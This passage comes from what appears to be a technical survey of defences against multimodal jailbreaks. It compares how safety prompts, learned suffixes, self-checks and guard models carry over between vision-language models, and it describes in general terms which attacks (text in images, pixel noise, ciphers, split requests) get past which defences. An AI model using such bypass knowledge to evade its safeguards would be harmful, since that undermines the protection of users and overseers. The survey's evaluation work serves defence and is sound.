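The matrices J_E and J_C describe how the outputs of the encoder and the connector respond to small changes in their inputs, and ∇_z log p depends on the language model. All three terms change when the target model has different parts, so a pattern that lowers the probability of harmful sentences on LLaVA-1.5 may have no effect on MiniGPT-4, or may raise that probability. This may also be why attack images often fail on other models.

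In their standard versions, LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and the other two models take 224 by 224. Noise made for LLaVA-1.5 therefore has to be shrunk to fit the other two, which averages neighbouring pixels and weakens any fine pattern.

The suffix depends on the source model in a similar way. The search scores each candidate token by multiplying the token's vector by a gradient, and both come from LLaVA-1.5. A model with a different vocabulary would also split the same string into different tokens.

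A different vocabulary probably does not explain the failure on InstructBLIP, because LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP all use language models descended from Llama, with the same basic vocabulary. The learned suffix also did as well as the written sentence on MiniGPT-4 under the unconstrained attack. A more plausible cause is InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which receives the user's instruction along with the image. A meaningless string may disturb the visual tokens as well as the text, whereas a sentence in plain English resembles the instructions used to train the Q-Former. A tester could check this by giving the suffix to the language model but not to the Q-Former.

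The written sentence relies only on the target's ability to follow an instruction, which all these models have to some degree. Combined with the noise, it still kept only 39% to 70% of its effect. A readable text can lose much of its effect if the target follows instructions poorly or rarely refuses.

Zhang and colleagues try to improve the image part of such defences by shrinking the image and surrounding it with a learned border, which leaves the picture's own pixels free of noise. To train the border, they compute the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests. They adjust the border so that harmful requests score higher along this direction and harmless ones score lower. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the MM-Vet score was 39.07, almost the same as without a defence. They also report that the border protects other models without retraining.

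The border is still optimised with gradients that pass through the source model's encoder and layers, so the argument about image noise applies to it too. Like Oh and colleagues' method, this defence pairs the border with a written safety prompt. Protection on a new model is therefore evidence for the border only if it exceeds what the safety prompt achieves alone.

### BlueSuffix and its suffix writer

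Instead of a fixed suffix, BlueSuffix has a trained suffix writer. Zhao and colleagues started from GPT-2 and used reinforcement learning to maximise

E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

R(y) is the judge's score, 0 or 1, for the target's answer *y*. The second term penalises the suffix writer π for how far it has moved from the original GPT-2, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. This keeps the suffixes close to ordinary text. UniGuard's token search has no such penalty.

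The training requests came from 13 topics in the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, after an attack called BAP had rewritten their text and added noise to their images. LLaVA produced all the answers. The researchers then used the same suffix writer, also without changes, on every other model.

Against BAP, the full system lowered the success rate from 61.02% to 4.65% on LLaVA-1.5, from 62.26% to 9.37% on MiniGPT-4 and from 58.48% to 6.78% on InstructBLIP. Retention is 0.92 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.96 on InstructBLIP, far above UniGuard's. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, with attack images made on LLaVA, the rate fell from 40.98% to 0.47%. Zhao and colleagues also report success rates of zero for four other attacks on all these models. Each of those tests used only 40 or 100 requests, so the true rate could be as high as about 7% for the smaller tests and 3% for the larger ones.

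Their "transferability" experiment changes the requests as well as the target. It tests the same four models on RedTeam-2K, 2,000 harmful requests not used in training. Since LLaVA is one of the four, comparing the other models with it still isolates the effect of changing the target. Against BAP, retention was 0.90 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.96 on InstructBLIP.

The differences were larger when the researchers sent the same requests with ordinary images and no attack. The rate of harmful answers fell from 33.80% to 8.00% on LLaVA, but only from 29.15% to 16.95% on MiniGPT-4, a retention of 0.55. The diffusion cleaner had no image noise to remove in this test, so the result depended on the two text components. Some of BlueSuffix's high retention against BAP may therefore come from the diffusion cleaner, which does not depend on the target model.

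The text rewriter may also account for much of it. Zhao and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to look for hidden risks in each request and, if it finds any, to rephrase the request so that another model will recognise them and refuse. A strong external model therefore does much of the work of detecting harm before the target receives anything. When the researchers removed components one at a time on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and Gemini, the suffix writer alone protected about as well as the rewriter alone, and the two together did better than either. This is some evidence that the suffixes transfer. However, the researchers did not compare the suffix writer with one trained on each target or with a fixed sentence, so the benefit of training on LLaVA's answers remains unknown.

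In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues compared BlueSuffix with their own defence on two models. They averaged success rates over six kinds of attack and harmful request, and measured usefulness with MM-Vet.

| Model and measure | No defence | BlueSuffix | SafetyReminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success | 76.1% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-Vet score | 27.9 | 15.6 | 28.0 |
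| LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmless questions refused | 2.3% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, attack success | 50.0% | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MM-Vet score | 52.3 | 13.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, harmless questions refused | 3.7% | 35.8% | 4.1% |

BlueSuffix did better on Qwen2-VL than on LLaVA when judged by attack success alone, but it also removed three quarters of Qwen2-VL's usefulness score and made the model refuse more than a third of harmless questions. Tang and colleagues do not say which model's answers were used to train the suffix writer they used, so it is unclear whether the defence was transferred unchanged.

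Zhao and colleagues had reported only a small drop in acceptable answers to harmless prompts, from 81.60% to 78.00%. They measured this only on LLaVA and with the same text instructions they used for diffusion cleaning. MM-Vet questions require the model to use the picture. Qwen2-VL's score for reading text in images fell from 57.7 to 10.2, which suggests that the cleaner destroyed fine detail. Its score for general knowledge fell almost as steeply, so refusals and rewritten questions probably contributed too. A target model that uses images well can lose more performance under this defence than LLaVA did.

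Protection also depended on the kind of attack. On Qwen2-VL, BlueSuffix lowered the success rate of ImgJP, which uses pixel noise, from 97.4% to 11.4%. It lowered the success rate of FigStep, which puts text in images, only from 26.6% to 21.1%, probably because large printed words survive the cleaning.

### SafetyReminder and learned vectors

SafetyReminder uses a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that need not correspond to any words. Tang and colleagues observed that models often begin a harmful answer and add a warning only at the end, so they insert the soft prompt in the middle of the answer to make the model refuse earlier.

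The defence uses a classifier that the researchers trained on the target's hidden states for 256 harmful and 256 harmless texts. While the model answers, the system temporarily appends the soft prompt after every 16 tokens and applies the classifier. If the score indicates harm, the soft prompt stays and the model continues from there, usually with a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes the soft prompt.

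Tang and colleagues trained the four vectors on harmful and harmless answers cut short at random points, keeping the model's own weights fixed. They wanted the model to refuse after a harmful beginning and continue normally after a harmless one, and the classifier to separate the two. On LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate across four of the tests was 19.7% when training left out the classifier's signal, compared with 6.2% for the full method.

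Such a soft prompt cannot be moved from LLaVA-1.5-7B to Qwen2-VL-7B, because LLaVA's language model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and Qwen's uses vectors of 3,584. Even if two models used vectors of the same length, the numbers would generally have different meanings in each. The classifier has the same limitation.

Tang and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each model, so their similar results on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL are evidence that refitting works. The relative reduction was 0.93 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen2-VL, with no loss of usefulness on either. Refitting needs only 512 image-and-text examples and adjusts only four vectors. But it requires access to the target model's weights and hidden states, so a defender can't use it on a model that accepts only text and images through a provider's interface.

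## Adding safety prompts or asking the target to check itself

A defender who can reach a model only through a provider's interface can still add text to its input or ask it to review its own answers. AdaShield, SHIELD, ECSO and JailGuard all work this way. They have few or no parts fitted to a particular model, so they are easy to install on a new one. But they depend on how well the target follows instructions, judges harm or already refuses harmful requests.

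### AdaShield

AdaShield-S, the version with a fixed safety prompt, tells the target to check the image for text or objects that suggest harmful or illegal activity, and to consider the image and instruction together. If the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous, the target should answer "I am sorry". Otherwise it should carry out the request.

The adaptive version, AdaShield-A, stores a collection of prompts, each paired with a harmful example, and for each new input uses the prompt paired with the most similar example. To build the collection, a second language model writes a prompt, the source model answers a harmful example with that prompt in place, and the second model revises the prompt if the answer is harmful. Like the training of BlueSuffix's suffix writer, this process favours wording that worked on the source model.

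With either version, the target must detect the harm before it can follow the instruction to refuse. The prompt should therefore add little protection to a model that reads images poorly or fails to connect an image with a request. A model that applies the warning too broadly is likely to refuse harmless requests.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested the fixed prompt on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. As predicted, the prompt helped more where the harm was easier to see. On MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful words appear only in the image, refusals rose from 6% to 12% on the 7B model and from 10% to 18% on the 13B model. On MOSSBench, whose harmful requests are more obvious, refusals rose from 14% to 32% on the 7B model and from 30% to 47% on the 13B model.

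These figures come from counting stock refusal phrases. *RapGuard* (Jiang, Tan and Yue, 2024) instead used GPT-4 and human reviewers to judge whether each answer was harmless. AdaShield raised the share of harmless answers from 51.4% to 85.9% on the same kind of MM-SafetyBench image, apparently also with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many answers were evidently harmless without containing a refusal phrase, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

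AdaShield's safety prompt also has some effect on a much newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) attacked the model by placing eight examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. AdaShield lowered the attack's success rate from 57.65% to 36.38% when the attack used images and from 53.08% to 34.80% when it used text, relative reductions of 0.37 and 0.34. Adding examples of safe behaviour instead lowered the rates almost as much, to 38.10% and 36.47%.

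### SHIELD and Agentic Moderation

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *SHIELD*, replaced the general safety prompt with one chosen for each request. Their system has four steps:

1. A classifier outside the target, such as GPT-5-mini, assigns the image and text to one or more of 45 categories, such as fraud or malware.
2. The system looks up the policy for each category and applies the strictest.
3. It writes a prompt that lists what the target should and should not do, with an instruction to block the request, reframe it or go ahead.
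4. It sends this prompt to the target along with the original request.

Even "block" is only an instruction, so the harmful request still reaches the target, which may answer it anyway. Since the classifier works the same way for every target, SHIELD's results should vary mainly with how well each model follows the added text.

Ren and colleagues sent 100 requests from each of five attack collections to five models. They sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and failures to follow the request, such as irrelevant text. The refusal column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two categories.

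| Model | Harmful answers | Failures to follow | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% | 15% → 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% | 20% → 39% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% | 25% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% | 21% → 52% |

The SHIELD paper reports consistent reductions in harmful answers across all the models, but its figures show a clear reduction only on the two LLaVA models. The changes on the two Qwen models are small enough to be due to chance. On Llama 3.2, the rate of harmful answers doubled, an increase that chance would not easily explain.

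Llama 3.2's undefended rate was low mostly because the model failed to follow the request. With SHIELD's text added, it gave relevant answers more often. Most of these were refusals, but some were harmful. It is uncertain how much refusals improved, because the paper's separate figures for the five attacks imply that failures to follow the request fell only to about 50%, not 36%.

SHIELD also failed against FigStep, an attack that puts text in an image. On Qwen2-VL, it raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 86%, while refusals fell from 21% to 9%. This may be because the instruction to reframe calls for a safe, educational answer instead of a refusal. In one published example, a model received a FigStep request for tools to fake business transactions, with guidance to teach the user about fraud instead. The model still described suitable kinds of software and added a warning to use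 them lawfully.

Ren and colleagues also tested SHIELD with parts removed on two models. On LLaVA-1.5, a short set of general rules lowered the rate of harmful answers to 54%, slightly better than the full system's 56%. The category-specific rules without an action gave a rate of 71%, no improvement over having no defence. On Llama 3.2, all three versions gave 12%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with a different classifier, Gemma-2.5-Lite, changed each figure by at most 2 points. A defender moving SHIELD to a new model should therefore test the general rules alone before adding a classifier.

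*Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes a later system by the same group. It keeps the category-specific prompt and adds a second check, in which a component called the Reflector examines the target's answer. If the Reflector finds a problem, it describes the problem and a correction, and the target answers again. The target no longer has to judge harm itself, but it still has to follow the correction.

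| Model | No defence | Category prompt | Reflector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63% | 64% | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 26% | 26% | 23% |

As with SHIELD, these attack success rates fell somewhat on LLaVA, did not fall on Qwen2.5-VL and rose on Llama 3.2. The paper's summary gives a reduction of 7 to 19 percentage points, which fits only the LLaVA models. Adding the Reflector to the category prompt changed the success rate by at most 3 points on any model, which suggests that detecting harm better does little if the target doesn't act on it.

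The two papers also report different results for the same defence. With the category prompt alone, LLaVA-1.6 gave harmful answers 66% of the time in *Agentic Moderation* but 52% in *SHIELD*, and Llama 3.2 did so 26% and 12% of the time, although both papers report the same undefended rates. The implementations may differ, since screening took about 0.015 seconds in the later system and more than a second in the earlier one. The 14-point gap is larger than most of the reported improvements, so a defender can't safely rely on a published result for the same model without repeating the test.

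### ECSO

ECSO adds nothing to the first request. In the configuration tested in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, it works as follows:

1. The target begins an answer, up to 32 tokens long.
2. The target receives that answer and says whether it is harmful, yes or no.
3. If it says yes, it describes the image in words.
4. It answers the question again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless.

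Step 2 relies on the target's judgement, and step 4 relies on the refusals it learned from text. ECSO should work well when the target answers a request with an image but would refuse the same content in words. It should do little against attacks that succeed through text alone, because removing the image leaves the attack in place. It should also fail if the target begins its answer with a long harmless introduction, since the check covers only the first 32 tokens.

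The same paper tested ECSO as a baseline for FlowGuard, its own detector. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VLSafe, a collection of harmful requests with images. It also includes CIDER, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image and flags an attack if the cleaning changes the image's meaning too much. CIDER is a useful comparison because it can do this without querying the target.

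| Attack | LLaVA: none | LLaVA: ECSO | LLaVA: CIDER | Qwen: none | Qwen: ECSO | Qwen: CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 39.6% | 11.5% | 33.9% | 40.8% | 12.1% | 34.5% |
| Words disguised as character art | 55.4% | 52.0% | 48.7% | 56.5% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| Pixel noise | 53.2% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 54.5% | 7.9% | 12.8% |
| Colour cipher across image and text | 93.5% | 15.1% | 24.9% | 94.2% | 15.8% | 25.8% |

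The prediction about text attacks holds on both models. ECSO barely changed the success rate of requests disguised as character art, but it blocked most of the pixel-noise and colour-cipher attacks that succeeded without it. With LLaVA as the reference, ECSO's retention on Qwen2.5-VL is 0.99 for direct requests, pixel noise and the cipher. CIDER's retention is about the same for pixel noise and the cipher.

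This apparently excellent transfer is between two models that were almost equally vulnerable without the defence. Their undefended rates differ by less than 1.5 points on all four attacks, whereas SmoothGuard's tests had found a wide gap between them. These results therefore show that ECSO works on two models with similar weaknesses, but not what happens on a target with much stronger or weaker refusals.

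Results on Qwen3-VL-8B are less uniform. Zhang and colleagues found that ECSO lowered the success rate of their image attack from 57.65% to 31.31% and of their text attack from 53.08% to 29.88%, relative reductions of 46% and 44%. ECSO did better than AdaShield on every test set, but it reduced attack success far less than it had against pixel noise on the older models.

The reduction for text is surprising because, on LLaVA-1.5, ECSO lowered the success of a similar attack, which put 64 false examples before the request, only from 58.4% to 57.1%. Qwen3-VL may be better at recognising harmful answers. The difference could also come from the smaller number of examples or how each group set up ECSO. For instance, if the second request leaves out the false examples along with the image, ECSO would remove the attack. Testing one implementation on both models would settle this.

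Some independent evidence supports letting a model check itself. Long and colleagues compared how often models refused a request with how often they said they would refuse it. The models were somewhat stricter when asked for a judgement, and adding a defence widened the gap. However, the models were judging the request, while ECSO has the target check an answer it has already begun.

### JailGuard

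JailGuard makes altered copies of the input, for example by rotating or masking the image or changing some of the words. It treats the input as an attack if the target's answers to the copies differ in meaning by more than a threshold.

How often the answers disagree depends on how often the target refuses. Suppose it refuses each altered copy of a harmful request independently with probability *q*. The chance that *N* copies produce both refusals and answers is

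P(mixed) = 1 − q^N − (1 − q)^N

With eight copies, the chance is 39% for *q* = 0.06 and 96% for *q* = 0.33. It is low again when *q* is close to 1, but then the target hardly needs the defence.

Long and colleagues measured how often LLaVA-1.5 refused inputs with a masked or flipped image, though they did not test JailGuard itself. On MM-SafetyBench, the 7B model refused 5% to 7% of the altered harmful requests, about the same as the 6% it refused without any change. On MOSSBench, the 13B model refused 32% to 34%. By the formula, JailGuard would get mixed answers to at most about two fifths of the harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench and nearly all the requests on MOSSBench. The true figures would be lower if the model always refuses some requests and never refuses others.

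Attacks that use fragile pixel noise should be easier to catch, because altering the image can destroy the noise and restore a refusal. Harmful answers can also differ enough from one another to exceed the threshold. The formula is therefore only a guide to attacks that survive the alterations, such as large printed text.

The threshold can also block harmless questions, because a target may answer them differently when the image changes, especially if they concern a small detail. This could explain why JailGuard made Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 much less useful in Weng and colleagues' tests but barely affected LLaVA-1.6. A threshold set on a model with stable answers would block many harmless questions on a less stable one, so a defender should at least reset it using the new target's answers to harmless questions.

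### More refusals or better separation

A defence can make a model refuse more requests of every kind, or help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Long and colleagues call these effects "safety shift" and "harmfulness discrimination". To measure both, they asked each model whether it would comply with a request or refuse it, and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing. They averaged the results from two versions of the question with the answer options swapped, since models can favour one option regardless of its meaning.

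They then compared the average probabilities for harmful and harmless requests, and the distance between the two sets of probabilities. A greater distance means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better.

| Defence on LLaVA-1.5-13B | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AdaShield's fixed prompt | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Six example exchanges | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
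| Image replaced by a caption | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Request's intention stated first | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

AdaShield's prompt mainly raised refusals in general. The six example exchanges, three of which showed a refusal, raised them even more and left the distance unchanged. Replacing the image with a caption, which resembles the second half of ECSO, raised the probability of refusal only for harmful requests.

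Long and colleagues found both effects again on LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and a text-only Llama model. But on one of the vision-language models, the example exchanges reduced the distance from 0.53 to 0.45 while raising refusals of both kinds. A defence that increases the distance on one model can therefore reduce it on another, even if it still raises refusals.

A general rise in refusals seems more likely to appear on a new model than better separation does. SHIELD raised the refusal rate on all five of its targets, by 4 to 31 points. This did not reliably make the models safer, because on Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 the extra refusals replaced failures to follow the request rather than harmful answers. Better separation is more useful, but it requires a target that can describe the harmful part of an image and recognise the danger in that description.

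These probabilities do not always predict what a model will do. On MM-SafetyBench, replacing the image with a caption barely changed the 13B model's probability of refusing harmless requests. But on MOSSBench, it raised the share of harmless requests the model actually refused from 4% to 11%, compared with 8% for AdaShield's prompt.

### The cost on harmless requests

MOSSBench's harmless requests look suspicious, so they are a demanding test of false positives. On the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, AdaShield's fixed prompt raised refusals of these requests only from 3% to 4%, and replacing the image with a caption raised them to 6%. Both defences increased refusals by more on the 13B model.

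Combining the two gave very different results. On MM-SafetyBench, the 7B model refused 96% of harmful requests but also 75% of harmless ones, while the 13B model refused 60% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. On MOSSBench, the 7B model refused 84% of harmless requests and the 13B model refused 28%. A defender who tuned this combination on the 13B model would not have known that it would make the 7B model almost unusable.

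SHIELD's five test collections contain only attacks, so they give no false positive rate. For Agentic Moderation, Ren and colleagues measured accuracy on MMBench, a set of ordinary questions about images. With both checks in place, accuracy rose by 2 points on each LLaVA model and fell by 2 on Qwen2.5-VL and by 6 on Llama 3.2. All the scores are even percentages, which would fit a sample of only 50 questions, so the 6-point fall may represent three answers. The defence also increased harmful answers on Llama 3.2, so any loss of accuracy there came with no gain in safety.

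Studies disagree on whether AdaShield makes models more or less useful. Jiang and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA-7B's MM-Vet score from 33.2 to 36.0 but slightly lowered the scores of CogVLM and MiniGPT. Weng and colleagues had found that AdaShield-A halved LLaVA-1.5's score. The two groups may have used different versions of the defence or different sets of stored prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured a small loss for Qwen3-VL-8B on general benchmarks, from 72.1 to 70.8 with AdaShield and to 69.7 with ECSO.

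How much ECSO reduces accuracy depends on how often the target wrongly flags its own answers as harmful. In the FlowGuard tests, accuracy with ECSO fell from 82.1% to 78.1% on MOSSBench and from 56.2% to 51.2% on VizWiz, a set of often blurred photographs taken by blind people. CIDER did far worse on VizWiz, at 35.2%, because its diffusion model damages images that are already hard to read. The FlowGuard paper does not break these results down by model, so it does not show whether ECSO's false alarms increase on a new target.

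RapGuard tests the self-check more directly. It has the target write a safety prompt for each request, but uses the prompt only if the target first judges its own answer harmful. Without that check, the MM-Vet score fell from 33.2 to 29.0 on LLaVA, from 50.0 to 45.0 on CogVLM and from 14.8 to 12.0 on MiniGPT. With the check, all three scores equalled their undefended values. This suggests that three quite different models could recognise their own ordinary answers as harmless. But a model that judged every answer harmless would get the same scores, so a defender also has to measure how often the target recognises its harmful answers.

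## Placing a separate guard model around the target

ECSO and AdaShield depend on the target to recognise harm. A guard model is a separate model that does this instead. An input guard checks the request before the target receives it. An output guard checks the target's answer, usually together with the request, before the user receives it. A defender can add either kind without access to the target's weights. However, an output guard depends on the target more directly than an input guard does, because it has to judge whatever the target writes.

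### Input guards

An input guard's output depends only on the request. If its weights, instructions and threshold stay fixed, it blocks the same requests whether the target is LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-5. Its false positive rate on a given set of harmless inputs is therefore the same for every target. In deployment, the rate changes only if users send different inputs, for example more scanned forms to a target that reads documents well.

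The protection can still differ between targets. An attack succeeds only if it passes the guard and the target then gives a harmful answer, so the relative reduction is

r = B / S

Here S is the number of attacks that succeed on the undefended target, and B is the number of those that the guard blocks. The guard blocks the same attacks every time, but different attacks succeed on different targets.

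Suppose a test contains 50 requests written as text in an image and 50 encoded with a cipher. The guard blocks 90% of the image requests and 10% of the cipher requests. Without the guard, 20 image requests and no cipher requests succeed on a target that can't decode the cipher. The guard stops about 18 of those 20, a relative reduction of 0.90. On a more capable target, the same 20 image requests succeed along with 30 cipher requests, and the guard stops about 21 of the 50, a relative reduction of 0.42. Retention is therefore 0.42/0.90, or 0.47, even though the guard blocked the same requests in both cases.

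This does make testing cheap. A tester can record the guard's verdicts once, then combine them with the undefended results of each new target.

A target may also receive input that the guard does not. In the tests for *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B received only the text of each request. Three guards that can process images, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, SingGuard-4B and Shieldstral-1.0-3B, also received only text when the request included a video, so they could not detect a harmful instruction that appeared only in the video.

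A guard that accepts images may process them in less detail than the target. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that NVIDIA built from Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 condenses each image to 256 tokens, so a target that keeps more tokens for a large screenshot could read small print that the guard misses. Nemotron 3.5 also accepts only one image at a time, so it can't check images together when the target accepts several.

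Some guards handle images poorly when no text accompanies them. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on three sets of images without text. They measured F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful items that the guard flags, FP the number of harmless items it flags and FN the number of harmful items it misses. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every image safe, so its F1 was zero on all three sets. Its accuracy was still between 55.8% and 75.0%, because that share of the images was harmless. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reported an F1 of 0.48 out of 100 for the same guard on another set of images, but 54.86 on images paired with text. Meta designed the guard to check conversations, and a defender who used it to screen uploaded pictures would get almost no protection.

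### Output guards

When the target changes, an output guard receives different answers to the same requests. One model may give a numbered list of instructions, another may open with a warning and then comply, and a third may put the harmful details in a story. A guard trained on one model's answers can learn stylistic features that happen to accompany harm in those answers. Another model's harmful answers may lack these features, so the guard may be less accurate on them even though its weights have not changed.

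An output guard doesn't need to interpret the attack. If the target decodes a disguised request and complies, the harmful content often appears in its answer as ordinary text.

This advantage is smaller if the guard's verdict depends heavily on the request. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this on three early versions of Llama Guard, which process only text. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, replaced every answer with a single space, and asked the guards to judge the answers. A blank answer is harmless, so the request should have made no difference. But the average probability of "safe" from Llama Guard 3 was 62.9% after safe requests and 16.4% after unsafe ones.

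A guard that reads the request along with the target's answer partly acts as an input guard, so changing the target affects it less. It may also block the target's refusals, because they follow unsafe requests. If a request looks harmless until the target decodes it, the guard may be more likely to let the answer through.

### Thirteen external defences on GPT-4o

In OmniSafeBench-MM, Jia and colleagues compared 13 defences that work outside the target. Seven are guard models. GuardReasoner-VL, LlavaGuard, QGuard and Llama Guard 4 check the input, while ShieldLM, Llama Guard 3 and MLLM-Protector check the output. When MLLM-Protector judges an answer harmful, a second model rewrites it. The UniGuard in this comparison is the image noise and suffix by Oh and colleagues, and DPS works from partial views of the image.

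The table shows attack success rates on GPT-4o. CS-DJ uses distracting images to draw the model's attention away from the harmful content, and the other three attacks are described earlier.

| Defence | Type | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.00% | 9.67% | 56.60% | 12.87% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Input guard | 19.07% | 8.47% | 55.60% | 3.00% |
| LlavaGuard | Input guard | 21.40% | 9.20% | 56.27% | 12.13% |
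| QGuard | Input guard | 18.67% | 2.60% | 0.13% | 1.13% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input guard | 21.60% | 9.40% | 55.67% | 1.27% |
| ShieldLM | Output guard | 21.07% | 9.07% | 56.27% | 7.20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output guard | 18.40% | 8.53% | 19.93% | 7.60% |
| MLLM-Protector | Output guard | 14.87% | 4.60% | 0.27% | 3.73% |
| AdaShield-S | Other | 9.07% | 1.27% | 37.93% | 1.40% |
| UniGuard | Other | 3.53% | 6.33% | 49.53% | 3.87% |
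| DPS | Other | 10.47% | 3.13% | 42.13% | 5.00% |
| JailGuard | Other | 3.13% | 9.13% | 56.13% | 10.07% |
| ECSO | Other | 13.20% | 8.27% | 27.47% | 5.67% |
| CIDER | Other | 3.20% | 9.20% | 55.47% | 10.13% |

Two output guards, Llama Guard 3 and MLLM-Protector, did better against MML, as one might expect because it disguises the request, but a third, ShieldLM, had no measurable effect. QGuard, which checks inputs, did best of all, so a guard's position doesn't determine how well it works. The spacing of the percentages suggests about 1,500 requests per attack, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the MML results. Jia and colleagues used different versions of Llama Guard on inputs and outputs, so their comparison can't show that it works better on outputs.

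HIMRD is an attack that splits a harmful request between image and text. Llama Guard 4, which checks both together, lowered its success rate by about 90%. LlavaGuard barely changed the rate, probably because it checks only the image.

More surprisingly, Llama Guard 4 did almost nothing against FigStep, which simply draws the request as text in an image. One possible reason is that GPT-4o already refuses most FigStep requests, and the few that succeed may be borderline cases that the guard also classifies as safe. If so, the guard would look much more effective on a target that refuses less, because it would block obviously harmful requests that the target would have answered.

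Jia and colleagues describe the attack success rates with ShieldLM and Llama Guard 3 as consistently low, at about 8% to 21%, but ShieldLM's result on MML falls far outside that range. On CS-DJ and FigStep, the rates with these two guards are low mainly because the rates on GPT-4o were already low without a defence.

Jia and colleagues scored only answers to harmful requests, so their comparison gives no false positive rate for any defence. QGuard and MLLM-Protector may have near-zero attack success rates on MML because they recognise the hidden harm, or because they block or rewrite almost anything that involves a cipher, including harmless puzzles. A defender should test harmless requests in the same disguise before relying on either result.

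Tests on one target can't show whether a defence transfers, however many defences and attacks they cover. Jia and colleagues also ran the defences on two open models, but they combined the results from all three targets, which hides any differences between the models.

### Evidence from changing the model that writes the answers

The most direct evidence on output guards comes from text-only models. Liu and colleagues (2024) grouped a set of jailbreak requests and answers from HarmBench by the model that wrote the answer, then measured the F1 of nine guards on answers from each of ten models. The table shows F1 out of 100 for five of the guards.

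| Guard | Source of training answers | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | Mistral | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard 2 | Internal Llama models | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Internal Llama models | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| HarmBench-Llama | Several models | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |

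Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's answers generalise less well. Aegis-Guard and WildGuard fit this explanation, with scores that varied by 58 and 15 points respectively. Aegis-Guard also did best on Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, which all descend from Mistral, the source of its training answers. Other guards fit the explanation less well. HarmBench-Llama was trained on answers from several models and still varied by 29 points, while Llama Guard 2 varied by only 19. The Llama Guard models were also not especially accurate on answers from Llama 2. The researchers did not test the explanation directly by retraining a guard on more varied answers.

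Part of the variation probably arises because F1 depends on the share of answers that are harmful. Suppose a guard flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 answers are harmful, its F1 is 0.90. If only 10 are harmful, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags another 9, and its F1 falls to 0.64. Llama 2 often refuses harmful requests, so it probably wrote few harmful answers, which would explain why eight of the nine guards had their lowest score on its answers. Many scores also match simple fractions, such as 66.7 (2/3) and 88.9 (8/9), which suggests that some groups contained few harmful answers.

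Even so, on the same Llama 2 answers, Aegis-Guard scored 31.2 and WildGuard 80.0. A defender who chose Aegis-Guard because it worked well on Zephyr would have badly overestimated its performance on Llama 2. To separate the two causes, a tester should report, for each target, the share of harmful answers the guard misses and the share of harmless answers it flags.

Liu and colleagues also measured whether each guard's stated confidence matched its accuracy. They used the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps:

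ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in group *m* and N is the total. WildGuard's error was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala. This difference matters when a defender uses a threshold other than the default. If a score of 0.8 means different things for different answering models, a threshold chosen on the source's answers can produce a different false positive rate on the target's.

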